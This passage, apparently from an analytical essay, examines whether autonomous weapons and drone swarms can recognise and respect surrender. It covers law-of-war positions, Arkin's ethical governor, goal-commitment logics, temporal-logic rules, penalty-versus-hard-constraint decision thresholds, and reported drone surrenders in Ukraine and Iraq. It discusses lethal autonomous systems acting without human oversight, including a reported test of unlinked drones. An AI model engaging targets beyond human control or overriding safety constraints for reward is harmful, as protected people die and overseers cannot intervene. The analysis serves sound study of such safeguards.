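The United States government also thinks existing law is sufficient. At a session of the UN expert group in March 2026, its delegation rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes the delegation's argument that the law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that a fixed standard of control would handicap forces whose enemies ignore it. In the delegation's view, responsibility stays with the people who design, approve and use the weapon. The right amount of judgement varies, so a system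 that shoots down incoming drones may need less of it than an armed drone circling over a city.

*Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* (2026), from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays the Guardian's report on the November review conference. According to this account, the United States said that President Trump and President Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week, but it was reluctant to accept a binding treaty. The wording is more favourable to "human control" than it was in March, though a third-hand paraphrase is poor evidence that the legal position has changed.

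Under the American position, as applied to surrender, the commander decides how closely anyone must watch a strike and is responsible if he judges badly. Mako and Al-Thani doubt that such judgement lasts through a long war. They cite accounts from Gaza of Israeli operators who spent about twenty seconds on each target suggested by the Lavender software before approving a strike.

### Artillery cannot see surrender either

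Suppose a howitzer crew fires at a trench 15 kilometres away, and the shell takes most of a minute to arrive. Ten seconds before it lands, the soldiers in the trench climb out with their hands up, and the shell kills them. The crew have not broken Article 41, because nobody had surrendered when they fired and they could not stop the shell afterwards. Missiles raise the same issue. Schmitt and Thurnher note that pilots routinely fire at aircraft they cannot see, using missiles that may have a range of more than 100 nautical miles, and that nobody seriously calls those missiles unlawful in themselves.

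The comparison is sound for a single shell, but guns usually fire more than once. If an observer reports white flags after the first salvo, the crew must not fire the second at the people showing them. Artillery therefore can't respond to a surrender for about a minute at a time, but a person can still call off the next salvo. A swarm that works through a list of targets by itself may make as many strikes without a person being able to stop it between them.

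This view fairly clearly permits a commander to send autonomous weapons against warships on the high seas, military radars, incoming missiles, and tanks in empty country. Civilians are unlikely to be near these targets, and surrender is either impossible or rare. The commander may also use a drone like a shell, for one strike on an infantry position that somebody has just checked.

A commander may not send a weapon where he should expect it to hit protected people unlawfully, or let it leave the area he assessed. Schmitt and Thurnher require some way to keep the weapon within a set area, and arguably a time limit too, since few places stay empty of civilians. In a footnote, Wood also rules out repeated strikes on the same troops by a weapon that cannot recognise wounds or surrender.

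The eight drones sent against the infantry squad could fail that last test, depending on how they attack. Each drone can strike only once, but if they arrive one after another, the second may kill men whom the first has wounded, so the swarm does not make a single strike. The commander would have to make all the drones hit together or have something check the squad between strikes.

### A drone that watches its target

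Unlike a shell in flight, a drone that circles over a squad for four minutes with its camera running can still be stopped. Article 57 requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including the military circumstances.

Defenders of the view can accept most of this, and Wood's own reasoning implies that they should. If the standard depends on sensors and distance, a drone 50 metres above a trench is much more like the infantryman than like the gunner. Schmitt and Thurnher say that the law may not hold an autonomous weapon to a higher standard than one that a human operates. By the same principle, it should not hold the autonomous weapon to a lower one, and a remote pilot who watched the squad raise their hands on his screen would have to call off the attack.

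They also require an attacker to use any sensors that would help identify the target, and outside sources such as a second drone, where militarily feasible. This requirement is meant to protect civilians, but Buchan's wider reading of precautions would extend it to people who have surrendered. Then a commander with a working video link and an operator free to watch it could hardly justify leaving it unwatched.

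The harder case is a jammed link, when no human can cancel the attack and feasibility depends on whether the drone's own software could have checked for surrender. Suppose the camera recorded the raised hands clearly, but the software had no category for them. That information was never available to any person, and under the Rendulic Rule the commander is judged only on what he could reasonably have known. Defenders can reply that he knew before launch what the software lacked. If he also expected the jamming, his decision to launch must be reasonable given both facts.

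### A commander who expects surrender

Now suppose the squad belongs to a surrounded garrison that has run out of food, and three other squads have surrendered since Monday. The commander knows this and sends a swarm that cannot recognise surrender. Although he has not ordered that there be no survivors, he has good reason to think some of the people he is attacking will try to surrender, and he has chosen a weapon that will kill them if they do.

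The reply is that he could lawfully shell the same garrison, because starving soldiers who are still fighting remain lawful targets. Under Wood's footnote, the swarm would be prohibited only if it guaranteed that everyone died, and most attacks leave survivors.

This reply works for a single strike but poorly for a long series of them. The commander who shells the garrison can stop when the white flags go up, so he can still accept a surrender he expects. If he launches an unattended swarm instead, he cannot accept one until the drones run out of targets or battery. He has arranged the attack so that surrender makes no difference to its outcome. That comes close to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, even if a few men happen to live. Whether it violates Article 40 depends, as with Sparrow's objection to long hunts, on whether the article obliges a commander to keep surrender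 possible.

### Two hours over a valley

The view is weakest for a swarm that circles for a long time and picks targets as they appear. It relies on the commander's judgement at launch that surrender is unlikely, and that judgement becomes less reliable the longer the swarm flies. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group of soldiers in a valley has a 1 per cent chance of surrendering in any ten minutes, independently of the others. If a drone reaches one group a minute after launch, the chance that the group surrenders before it arrives is about 0.1 per cent. At the same rate, the chance that at least one of ten groups surrenders during a two-hour patrol is about 70 per cent (1 − 0.99^120).

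Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a human last programmed it, but they do not say how long is too long. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, say that states have yet to settle, among other questions, how far in advance and from how far away someone may make the judgements the law requires. They trace the disagreement to two views of the law's purpose. If the law regulates only the effects of an attack, any mix of humans and machines is acceptable as long as the results are lawful. If it also requires people to make certain judgements themselves, a decision made two hours earlier may not count as a judgement about a man who has just raised his hands.

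It is also unclear who must call off the attack. Article 57 requires that an attack be cancelled once the relevant facts become apparent, but they may not become apparent to anyone if nobody is watching. Wood says that only people can carry out attacks and that the weapon merely executes a process after launch. He does not explain who is supposed to notice a surrender in the second hour.

American policy has a partial answer. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, requires a system to complete its attack within the time its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. This is a form of expiring permission, but the commander chooses when it expires, so a two-hour patrol would comply if the commander had intended two hours.

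## The case that stopping can be written into the objective

Some engineers would rather make the stop depend on surrender than on a time limit, which ends an attack whether or not anyone has surrendered. They would have the drone's software keep checking for surrender until the last moment, so that a surrender in the second hour of a patrol counts as much as one in the first minute.

Writing a stop into the objective can most directly remove the fault in which a camera records raised hands and the system does not respond. Nardacci (2026), in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, gives an invented example. A surveillance drone over a city flags fighters, and a human operator approves each attack. One fighter stops fighting and raises his hands. The software has no category for this, so it lists him as "still present in threat zone", and the operator, relying on the list, approves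 the strike. Nardacci, who founded an advocacy group called the Human Flag Association, does not claim that the law already requires any particular software. He argues only that leaving out a safeguard engineers could have built may deserve legal scrutiny.

### A veto between the decision and the weapon

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" with funding from the US Army Research Office. They named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that decides to attack and the hardware that releases the weapon. It can block or alter a strike but cannot start one.

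A proposed strike has to pass four checks:

1. The sensors must have identified the target with enough certainty. The mission plan fixes the threshold in advance.
2. No prohibition may apply. The governor stores prohibitions from the law of war, and from the mission's own rules, as short logical statements. One of them reads, in effect, "target identified AND target close to a cultural landmark". If any such statement is true, the governor blocks the strike.
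3. At least one positive instruction must apply, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. The absence of a prohibition is not enough.
4. The governor must find a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to civilians acceptable.

A surrender rule would look like the landmark rule: "target identified AND target has surrendered". In Arkin's algorithm, if a prohibition blocks the strike and a previously identified target has surrendered or been wounded, the governor reclassifies that target as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

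Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation, on a drone whose controller attacked every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the strike. In another, it found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor moved the release point to spare both buildings but allowed a strike that might kill people in the taxi. These scenarios show that a veto can restrain a controller that has no restraint of its own. Neither includes a surrender, and the team openly assumed that sensors would one day identify targets accurately.

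A separate veto is easier to test than rewritten attack software, because engineers can test a short list of prohibitions by itself. It also helps the swarm assign targets, because the governor reports which prohibition blocked a strike. If drone A turns away from a machine-gun team and its message includes "surrendered", the swarm can use that information to avoid sending drone B after the same team. B would still need its own governor in case the message never arrived.

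It is unclear whether any army has adopted the design. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman, in *Communications of the ACM*, that he had received little or no feedback from the US Defense Department, although it kept talking to him. The idea of running legal rules as software persists in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes turning rules of engagement into executable clauses. For the most sensitive kinds of attack, force would go ahead only if a separate check for each designated officer returned "allow", so that one compromised component could not authorise the attack. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

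Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a more limited system, which they call minimally-just autonomy. It would only prevent attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and those signalling surrender. Galliott argues that fears about speculative AI have held back improvements that would make today's weapons more lawful. The argument is strongest for the homing drones that armies already use. Adding a veto to such a drone could only reduce unlawful strikes, unless commanders trusted the veto enough to start using the drone in places they now avoid.

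### The "target-surrendered" rule

In *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), Nyagudi Musandu, an independent researcher in Nairobi, called Arkin's governor a bottleneck because it filters attacks only after the controller has proposed them. He also thought its fixed list of constraints might block many lawful attacks. In his own scheme, the weapon switches on only after the target's characteristics match a rule that allows an attack.

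Each time the sensors pick up a target, the software writes a time-stamped record of whether the target is hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined, what it is doing, and which friendly weapons are nearby. This record then triggers one of fourteen rules. Under the "target-surrendered" rule, the weapon tracks the target continuously but does not attack. Other rules call off the attack when a ceasefire takes effect, when the software finds a fault, or when the first identification turns out to be wrong. In Musandu's example, a missile is flying towards a target identified as a man planting a roadside bomb, but the target is a toddler playing marbles.

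Continuous tracking is a sensible part of the rule. If the weapon stopped tracking soldiers who had surrendered, it might detect them again a minute later and treat them as new targets. It would also fail to detect if they started fighting again.

As written, though, the rule applies to a target that complies with a demand to surrender. Under the law, a target can surrender without a demand, and a small drone may be unable to make one, so the rule would have to cover any clear surrender. Musandu also has an "override" rule, which cancels an earlier decision to attack, and a "by-pass" rule, under which the weapon records new information but leaves the earlier decision in force. He does not explain which applies when a target surrenders after the decision to attack, and under the by-pass rule the weapon would still strike.

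### Goals that lapse when their reason does

Computer scientists studied when an agent should give up a goal well before anyone applied the question to weapons. An agent is a person, robot or program that acts on its goals. It achieves little if it drops them at every distraction, and it wastes effort if it never drops them. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque tried to state exactly when an agent can give up a goal.

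Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly revised definition that ties the goal to a reason. To "believe" a statement here just means to treat it as true. An agent has a persistent goal *p*, relative to a reason *q*, if all of the following hold:

1. The agent believes that *p* is not true now.
2. It has the goal that *p* become true at some point.
3. It keeps that goal until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false.

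Suppose that *p* is "the squad is destroyed" and that the designer leaves out *q*, the reason for the commitment. Levesque and colleagues call such a commitment fanatical. If the soldiers raise their hands, the drone keeps attacking because *p* is neither true nor impossible. The soldiers are unhurt, and people standing still in the open are easier to hit than people in cover.

If *q*, the reason for the goal, is "the squad is still fighting", the surrender makes *q* false, and the goal can lapse once the software registers this. If the designer had instead chosen "headquarters wants the hill" as the reason, the surrender would not affect the goal.

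Even with the right reason, the definition needs two changes before it is safe for a weapon. It lets the agent drop the goal only when the agent believes that *q* is false. If the camera shows a man with his arms half raised, the software may be unable to tell whether he is still fighting, so it keeps the goal. A safer rule would end the goal as soon as the software no longer believes that he is fighting.

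The definition also sets a minimum for how long the goal lasts. It doesn't require the agent to drop the goal when the reason for it no longer holds, so the designer has to add that requirement.

Levesque and colleagues mention in a footnote that the reason can expire on a set date. An expiring permission is therefore a special case of the same idea, in which *q* is "the permission is still valid". They also extend the definition to teams, whose members must tell each other when a goal has lapsed. In a swarm, this communication depends on the radio.

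*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) sorts belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents into three kinds by how strongly they commit to their intentions. The last column of the table applies each kind of commitment to a drone that intends to destroy the squad.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until... | After the squad surrenders |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | The drone keeps attacking |
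| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | The drone keeps attacking, because it can still hit them |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer one of its goals | The drone stops, provided the surrender removes the goal |

Of these, only open-minded commitment could make the drone stop attacking when the squad surrenders. It makes the drone's intentions depend on its goals, but a separate rule has to delete the goal at the surrender. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent cannot intend something that is not among its goals, so deleting the goal is enough to end the intention.

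They also describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It may change its goal, but it does not reconsider a method once it has committed to one. This would be a bad design for a swarm, because the planning software might remove the squad from its target list while a drone that had already begun its dive carried on to impact. A surrender has to cancel any dive in progress as well as the plan to attack.

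### "Destroy the target" or "end the threat"

The designer could change the goal instead of adding a reason. If *p* is "the squad no longer threatens our troops", a surrender makes *p* true, and even a blindly committed drone stops once its software registers this. Musandu's scheme takes roughly this approach, with the weapon checking after each strike whether the target is still hostile and attacking again only if it is.

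The change also suits how a swarm divides its work, because the first drone to recognize the surrender can mark the task as finished instead of leaving it to be reassigned by auction.

The difficulty is defining a threat. A soldier asleep in a camp ten kilometres behind the front threatens nobody at that moment, yet on the ordinary reading of the law an enemy may attack him. A commander who wants to keep that option might define a threat as anyone able to fight later. Under that definition, a man who has surrendered with his rifle at his feet is still a threat, and so is a wounded man who may recover. The drone would then behave much as if it had been ordered to destroy the squad.

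A designer would therefore do better to combine the threat objective with a separate ban on striking people who have surrendered. "Destroy" may still be the right objective for equipment, and the software could delay a strike on a tank until its surrendered crew had walked clear.

### Rules about time

Engineers can also state the stop as a rule about every moment of the flight, using temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Rao and Georgeff use a version in which the future branches, and something is "inevitable" if it is true in every possible future and "optional" if it is true in at least one. A ban on striking has to be inevitable, because an optional ban would still allow futures in which the swarm strikes the squad.

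The simplest rule says that once the drone has detected a surrender, it never strikes:

ALWAYS (surrender detected → ALWAYS NOT strike)

The arrow means "if... then". The outer "always" makes the rule apply whenever the detection happens, and the inner one keeps the ban in force from then on.

No real drone can fully obey this rule. If it detects the surrender five metres from the soldiers while flying at 20 metres a second, it has a quarter of a second left, which may be too little time to turn. A version with a time limit allows for that:

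ALWAYS (surrender detected → NO strike later than 0.5 seconds afterwards)

The drone covers 10 metres in half a second. If it detects the surrender from further away than that, it must miss. If it is closer, the rule allows the strike, because its designers did not expect it to turn in time. The limit makes the last abort point explicit, so reviewers can ask whether the designers could have built the drone to turn away in less than half a second. Without that review, a designer could comply by setting a longer limit than the drone needs.

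Both rules begin with "surrender detected", and a program can detect a surrender only through its sensors. Suppose smoke hides the squad from the moment they raise their hands until the drones hit them. The software would never detect the surrender, so it would break neither rule. A mathematical proof that the software always obeys both rules would still be correct.

To connect the rules to real surrenders, the designer also needs a claim about how quickly the drone detects them. Suppose it detects every surrender within three seconds and obeys the half-second limit. Then anyone who surrenders more than 3.5 seconds before impact is safe. At 20 metres a second, the drone is then more than 70 metres away. Engineers can verify much of the half-second limit in advance because it depends on software and flight control. Detection within three seconds depends on the camera, weather, smoke and the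 soldiers' posture, and neither logic nor testing can prove that the drone will achieve it for every surrender.

### How large a penalty is enough

Some controllers follow no explicit list of rules. Their designers assign a number to each outcome, and the controller chooses the action with the highest expected total. Suppose hitting a target who is still fighting scores 10, hitting one who has surrendered costs *c*, and holding fire scores zero. Let *p* now be the probability that the system assigns to the target having surrendered. The expected score of a strike is:

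10 × (1 − *p*) − *c* × *p*

The system attacks when this is above zero, which means when *p* is below 10/(10 + *c*).

If *c* is 10, the threshold is 10/20, or 50 per cent. The system will attack someone it considers 49 per cent likely to have surrendered. If *c* is 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10 per cent. The designer may feel that either penalty takes surrender seriously, but they lead to very different behaviour:

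| Probability of surrender | Expected score of a strike, *c* = 10 | Expected score of a strike, *c* = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +9 (attack) | +5 (attack) |
| 20% | +6 (attack) | −10 (hold fire) |
| 60% | −2 (hold fire) | −50 (hold fire) |

A low penalty can make a good detector useless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have surrendered. The detector flags 19 of them but also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 still fighting. A flagged target therefore has a 28 per cent chance of having surrendered (19 out of 68).

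With a penalty of 10, that is below the 50 per cent threshold, so the system attacks every flagged target and hits all 20 who surrendered. With a penalty of 90, it holds fire on all 68 flagged targets. It then hits only the one surrendered target that the detector missed, but forgoes 49 lawful attacks, or 5 per cent of the total. The detector is the same in both cases, so an investigator who looked only at its accuracy would never find out why the first system killed so many people who had surrendered.

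A large penalty also has less effect if the reward for attacking rises. Suppose the designers keep *c* at 90 but raise the reward for hitting an enemy commander to 200. The threshold becomes 200/290, so the system will attack a commander even if it calculates a probability of up to 69 per cent that he has surrendered. The threshold also rises if holding fire loses points, for instance because the drone's battery runs out and the army loses the drone. If that loses 5 points, the threshold for an ordinary target rises from 10 to 15 per cent.

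With a hard constraint, the designer instead forbids any strike when *p* is above a set limit, say 1 per cent, and the system maximises its score only among the remaining actions. The system then cannot strike someone who has probably surrendered, however large the reward for hitting an enemy commander. This is closer to Article 41, which does not let an attacker weigh a surrendered person's life against military advantage. The prohibitions in Arkin's governor work the same way, since an instruction to attack cannot override them.

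A hard constraint still requires people to decide how much risk to accept, because *p* is almost never exactly zero. In the example, a target the detector has not flagged still has about a 0.1 per cent chance of having surrendered (1 out of 932). The 1 per cent limit permits strikes on these targets, while a limit of zero would prohibit every strike. But people have to choose the limit openly, and it stays the same if someone later changes the value of a target. If training has produced a controller whose behaviour departs from the reward, enforcing the constraint in separate software also offers some protection.

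### When the attack may resume

A permanent ban on striking someone who has surrendered goes further than Article 41, under which a hostile act or an attempt to escape ends the protection. It would also reward anyone who faked a surrender. A better rule replaces the permanent ban with "until":

ALWAYS (person has surrendered → NOT strike that person UNTIL that person commits a hostile act)

Under Rao and Georgeff's definition of "until", the hostile act need never happen, though in ordinary speech the word suggests that it eventually will. Their definition is needed here so that a soldier who never fights again stays protected for as long as the swarm is in the air.

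The words "that person" also matter. Musandu's scheme includes an "attack-aggressor" rule, under which a weapon that detects hostile action attacks its source or the source's "supporting structures". If one member of the squad fires while the other seven have their hands up, a loose reading of this rule could make all eight targets. To handle a partial surrender like the one at Goose Green, the software has to keep a separate record for each person and attribute each shot to whoever fired it. It must not count a shot of unknown origin as evidence against any particular person.

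A drone must not cancel a surrender because it has lost sight of it. Suppose a drone holds fire whenever it puts the probability of surrender above 10 per cent. A man raises his hands, and the estimate jumps to 90 per cent. Smoke then hides his arms from the camera, and the estimate falls to 8 per cent. With a single threshold, the drone resumes its attack, although the man has done nothing. Arkin's governor recalculates its evidence in every cycle, so it would avoid this only if the change to non-combatant status carried over from one cycle to the next. The system should therefore store the surrender and delete it only on positive evidence of a hostile act. That evidence should be stronger than the evidence needed to stop, because killing someone the law protects is a worse mistake than calling off one attack unnecessarily.

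Escape is harder to specify because a soldier who walks off after surrendering may be trying to escape, looking for someone to surrender to, or going to help a wounded friend. When no captor is present to tell him where to go, a camera may not be able to distinguish these cases. The law allows but does not require an attack on an escaping soldier, so a designer can have movement alone alert a person but never restart the attack.

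The same reasoning supports requiring a new human decision before every restart. Under that rule, the drones keep holding fire if the radio link has failed. That is a small loss when only drones are in danger, but friendly infantry advancing behind the swarm could be killed if the surrender was a trick. A commander in that position may want the drones to return fire without waiting for a human decision, and could ask for a narrower exception that lets them attack a person they have detected firing after the surrender.

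### Correct rules and wrong inputs

Every rule described so far takes "surrendered", or a probability of surrender, as an input. Critics reply that this skips the hard part, which is recognising surrender. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is more optimistic. It lists basic signs of surrender and surrender beacons among the things software could recognise, and rates such problems as easy to difficult, "but not impossible". But its worked example is software that finds Red Cross markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile hospital. Unlike raised hands, a painted cross looks the same in every army and stays still, so success in finding the markings is little evidence that software could recognise surrender.

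The engineers' best answer is that they can program a system to hold fire when the situation is unclear. In Musandu's scheme, if the sensor record triggers two rules at once, such as one that permits an attack and one that reports a surrender, the software waits for a new record and cancels any action it has not yet carried out. Nardacci similarly suggests that a weapon should not engage while a possible surrender remains unresolved, and should refer unclear cases to a person. Arkin's team proposed that a drone could manoeuvre to get a better look when the identification of a target is too uncertain.

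Referring a case to a human operator takes time. Nardacci cites research in which people respond to a simple expected signal in roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds, whereas decisions about lethal force can take seconds. If the operator needs five seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 100 metres before it gets an answer. A drone that refers the case from 50 metres away will hit the squad before the operator has decided. It therefore has to turn away before referring the case, which uses battery and may give the enemy a chance to shoot it down.

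A different objection is that no formula can cover everything. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) uses variations on the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who will be killed, to construct situations where a machine provably cannot meet the ethical standards set for it. These situations range from openly contradictory goals to less obvious conflicts. This is a serious problem for a machine meant to satisfy all of ethics. It matters less for a ban on striking people who have surrendered, because a machine can obey any number of prohibitions by doing nothing. A conflict arises only if the designer also gives the machine absolute duties to attack, or if it has passed the last abort point and doing nothing is no longer possible.

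Holding fire when in doubt works only if the software's probabilities reflect the doubt. If it labels a man with raised hands as a man raising a rifle, and assigns a 0.1 per cent probability to surrender, no rules conflict and the system sends nobody a question. Raising the penalty from 90 to 900 would not help, since the threshold would still be above 0.1 per cent. The probabilities must be accurate, even if the formula is correct. If one in ten of the targets that the system rates at 0.1 per cent has in fact surrendered, both the penalty and the hard constraint fail.

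A designer can reduce this danger by requiring positive evidence that a person is fighting, such as a muzzle flash from his position in the last few seconds, rather than just a lack of evidence that he has surrendered. Most people who have surrendered would then be safe even if the software could not recognise raised hands. But this rule would prevent many more attacks than the 5 per cent lost in the earlier example. The drones could no longer attack soldiers who were marching, digging trenches or asleep, and an army may want them for those targets.

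## What has happened when soldiers faced drones

No case documented by early December 2026 shows an autonomous weapon either stopping or continuing its attack after its target surrendered. Soldiers have surrendered to drones since 1991, but in the documented cases a person saw the surrender and decided what to do. A few weapons have reportedly chosen their own targets in combat, but the public accounts include no footage of what the people near those targets were doing.

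The record shows what human operators did when someone surrendered, which an unattended swarm would have to do by itself. It therefore cannot settle whether a swarm would stop.

### Bedsheets on Faylaka Island

During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri shelled Iraqi defences on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, using a small Pioneer reconnaissance drone to direct its guns. The battleship USS Wisconsin then sent its own Pioneer over the island. According to the U.S. Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)* (2020), the crew flew it low so that the Iraqis would hear the engine and know they were being targeted. The Iraqis waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets. The drone's crew understood the signal and called the ship's captain to ask what to do. The National Air and Space Museum adds that American ground troops later captured the men.

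The evidence for the surrender is good because the two accounts agree on it, though the Navy tells the story as an anecdote and leaves out the captain's answer. The Navy also writes that people tried to signal to the Pioneers of every American drone unit at some point, "possibly" to surrender, but doesn't say what happened to those people.

The Iraqis had a large advantage over a squad facing attack drones because the Pioneer was there to observe, and the danger came from the ship's guns. The captain could spare them by not firing again, and he had time to think about it.

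### The Apache crew's question

The best-known case of an attacker recognising an offer of surrender and attacking anyway involved a crewed helicopter rather than a drone. In February 2007, an Apache crew killed two Iraqi insurgents after a lawyer advised that nobody can surrender to an aircraft.

However, according to the fuller text of the log, printed by Common Dreams (2010), the men came out to surrender but then got back into their truck and drove north. The crew received clearance to fire only after that. The first missile missed. The men ran into a shack, and the crew got approval for a second attack, which killed them.

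Driving away could count as an attempt to escape, which ends the protection of Article 41. However, the log records the lawyer's rule about aircraft as the justification for the attack, with no mention of escape. Claude Bruderlein, a Harvard specialist in humanitarian policy, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the incident as recorded was a clear breach of international law (*US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents*, 2011). Adam Roberts, an Oxford scholar, called the lawyer's reasoning "dogmatic and wrong" and added that people on the ground must surrender to an aircraft clearly and unequivocally (*Professor Sir Adam Roberts comments on legality of armed forces killing surrendering*, Oxford Department of Politics and International Relations).

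Channel 4 News could not independently verify the logs. In a statement to the broadcaster, the Pentagon condemned the leak of classified documents and did not call them false.

Other helicopter crews in Iraq accepted surrenders, which the lawyer's advice had assumed was impossible. In January 2007, two men got out of a truck after a rocket attack and surrendered to a helicopter, and ground troops came to detain them. In another case, a crew kept a surrendering man in sight until troops arrived.

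If a designer wrote the same advice into a drone's software, the drone would recognise a surrender but disregard it. The Apache crew at least stopped to ask a lawyer, and a better lawyer could have answered differently.

### Following a drone into captivity

In November 2022, Ukraine released footage of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon, raised his hands and followed a drone to Ukrainian troops, who captured him, as Articles of War's *The “I Want to Live” Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* recounts. The surrender was unplanned, but according to Deccan Herald, its success persuaded the Ukrainian military that it could expand the idea, and by early December the General Staff had produced an instructional video.

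*The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023) describes a surrender procedure in which a Russian soldier contacts a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live" and receives instructions for a meeting.

1. He goes to the agreed place and waits for a small quadcopter.
2. When it appears, he keeps it in view and raises both hands.
3. The operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has seen the signal.
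4. The drone flies off in an obvious direction, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops.

The National Resistance Center of Ukraine tells a surrendering soldier to wait for another drone if the battery of the one he is following runs out. This arrangement removes much of the difficulty, because the operator already expects a surrender and both sides know the signals. By early 2023 Ukraine's surrender programme had received 1.2 million inquiries, according to the country's defence ministry, but it had publicly confirmed only one surrender to a drone. The number of inquiries is a poor guide to how often the method works.

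The Articles of War analysis, by two military lawyers, compares the drone's operator to a single infantryman sent to escort prisoners. The operator can see a soldier's raised hands, acknowledge them and lead him away. The analysis concludes that the soldier has surrendered once he follows the drone, even if it is unarmed. This reasoning depends on the operator's control, so it would not automatically cover a drone that could recognise raised hands but not acknowledge them. Buchan's view that an attacker must hold fire even if he cannot take prisoners would still protect a soldier surrendering to such a drone.

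The best-documented surrender during an attack took place on 9 May 2023, when drones were dropping explosives on Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript in a trench. He threw his gun aside, raised his hands and pleaded by gesture with the drone above him. The drone unit's commander later said the unit had an armed drone ready to kill him. Instead, the pilot dropped a note telling him to follow the drone if he wanted to surrender. He followed it, reportedly dodging a mortar round on the way.

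Anitin's life depended on the people watching the video. DroneXL (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a colonel gave the order "Try to take him alive". The pilot told the newspaper he felt sorry for the man. A rule about surrender would not require decisions this personal, but if the rule failed, software would have no pity to stop the attack.

The evidence for this surrender is strong but imperfect. Romanenko (2023), in *Occupier surrenders to Ukrainian drone near Bakhmut*, reported it the next day, citing the drone unit's commander, and the Wall Street Journal later interviewed both Anitin and the pilot. DroneXL places the trench in Kupiansk, not at Bakhmut as the other reports do. McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych, in *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says*, note that the published video is edited and that CNN had not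 seen the original. Anitin also gave his interview in detention, with a guard present.

### Hands up in front of a robot

In January 2026, the Ukrainian company DevDroid released footage of three soldiers in white camouflage coming out of an alley with their hands raised. A ground robot pointed a machine gun at them, and they crouched when ordered to over a loudspeaker. Dawat Media 24 reported that the footage is said to show an AI-enabled robot capturing Russian soldiers, and that human operators have so far remained in control of Ukraine's ground robots. A person therefore probably recognised the surrender and gave the orders, but the article does not identify that person or explain what the AI did.

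Buchan's third question is whether the person has submitted to the opponent's authority. An attacker can check this by giving a simple order, for example over a loudspeaker, and seeing whether the person obeys, but most attack drones have no way to do that.

Armies have begun to attack without infantry, so they may increasingly need machines that can accept a surrender. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces used dozens of ground robots and small drones to attack Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. People controlled all the machines remotely. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the attack. In April 2026, President Zelenskyy announced that drones and robots alone had captured an enemy position for the first time in the war.

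These cases prove that people can surrender to a remotely controlled machine, but not how often it works. Ukraine has a reason to publish the successes, since they encourage more Russians to give up. A soldier whose surrender an operator missed or ignored is much less likely to appear in an official video.

### Ten drones with no link

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to find and kill Russian soldiers without human help. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to about mid-2024. According to Glavnoe, the drones flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and then searched for targets. Operators later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the ten quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers,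 one truck".

The claim comes only from Kokhanovskyy. A military unit carried out the test without him present, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He supplies drone technology, so he may benefit from making it sound effective. But Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) notes that Ukraine bans its drones from choosing human targets on their own in the final stage of an attack, so the story is awkward for him to tell.

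The CSIS researchers, who interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, wrote that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Their paper covers events up to at least December 2024, so either they had not heard about the test or they did not count one trial as presence on the battlefield.

If the account is right, nobody on the attacking side could have responded to a Russian soldier who dropped his rifle to surrender. Kokhanovskyy said that the drones had no connection and sent back no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed". Only the software could have stopped an attack, and nothing in his description suggests that it checked for signs of surrender.

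Kokhanovskyy's words also sound like a promise of no survivors, which Article 40 forbids a commander to make, but he was not the commander. The reported results fell far short of his description.

It is also unclear whether the ten drones worked as a swarm. Several writers call them one, but the published details describe only ten drones searching the same area. The test may not have been the first of its kind. Dawat Media 24 cites a United Nations report suggesting that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones autonomously identified and attacked fighters in Libya in 2020.

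### Russia's V2U and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

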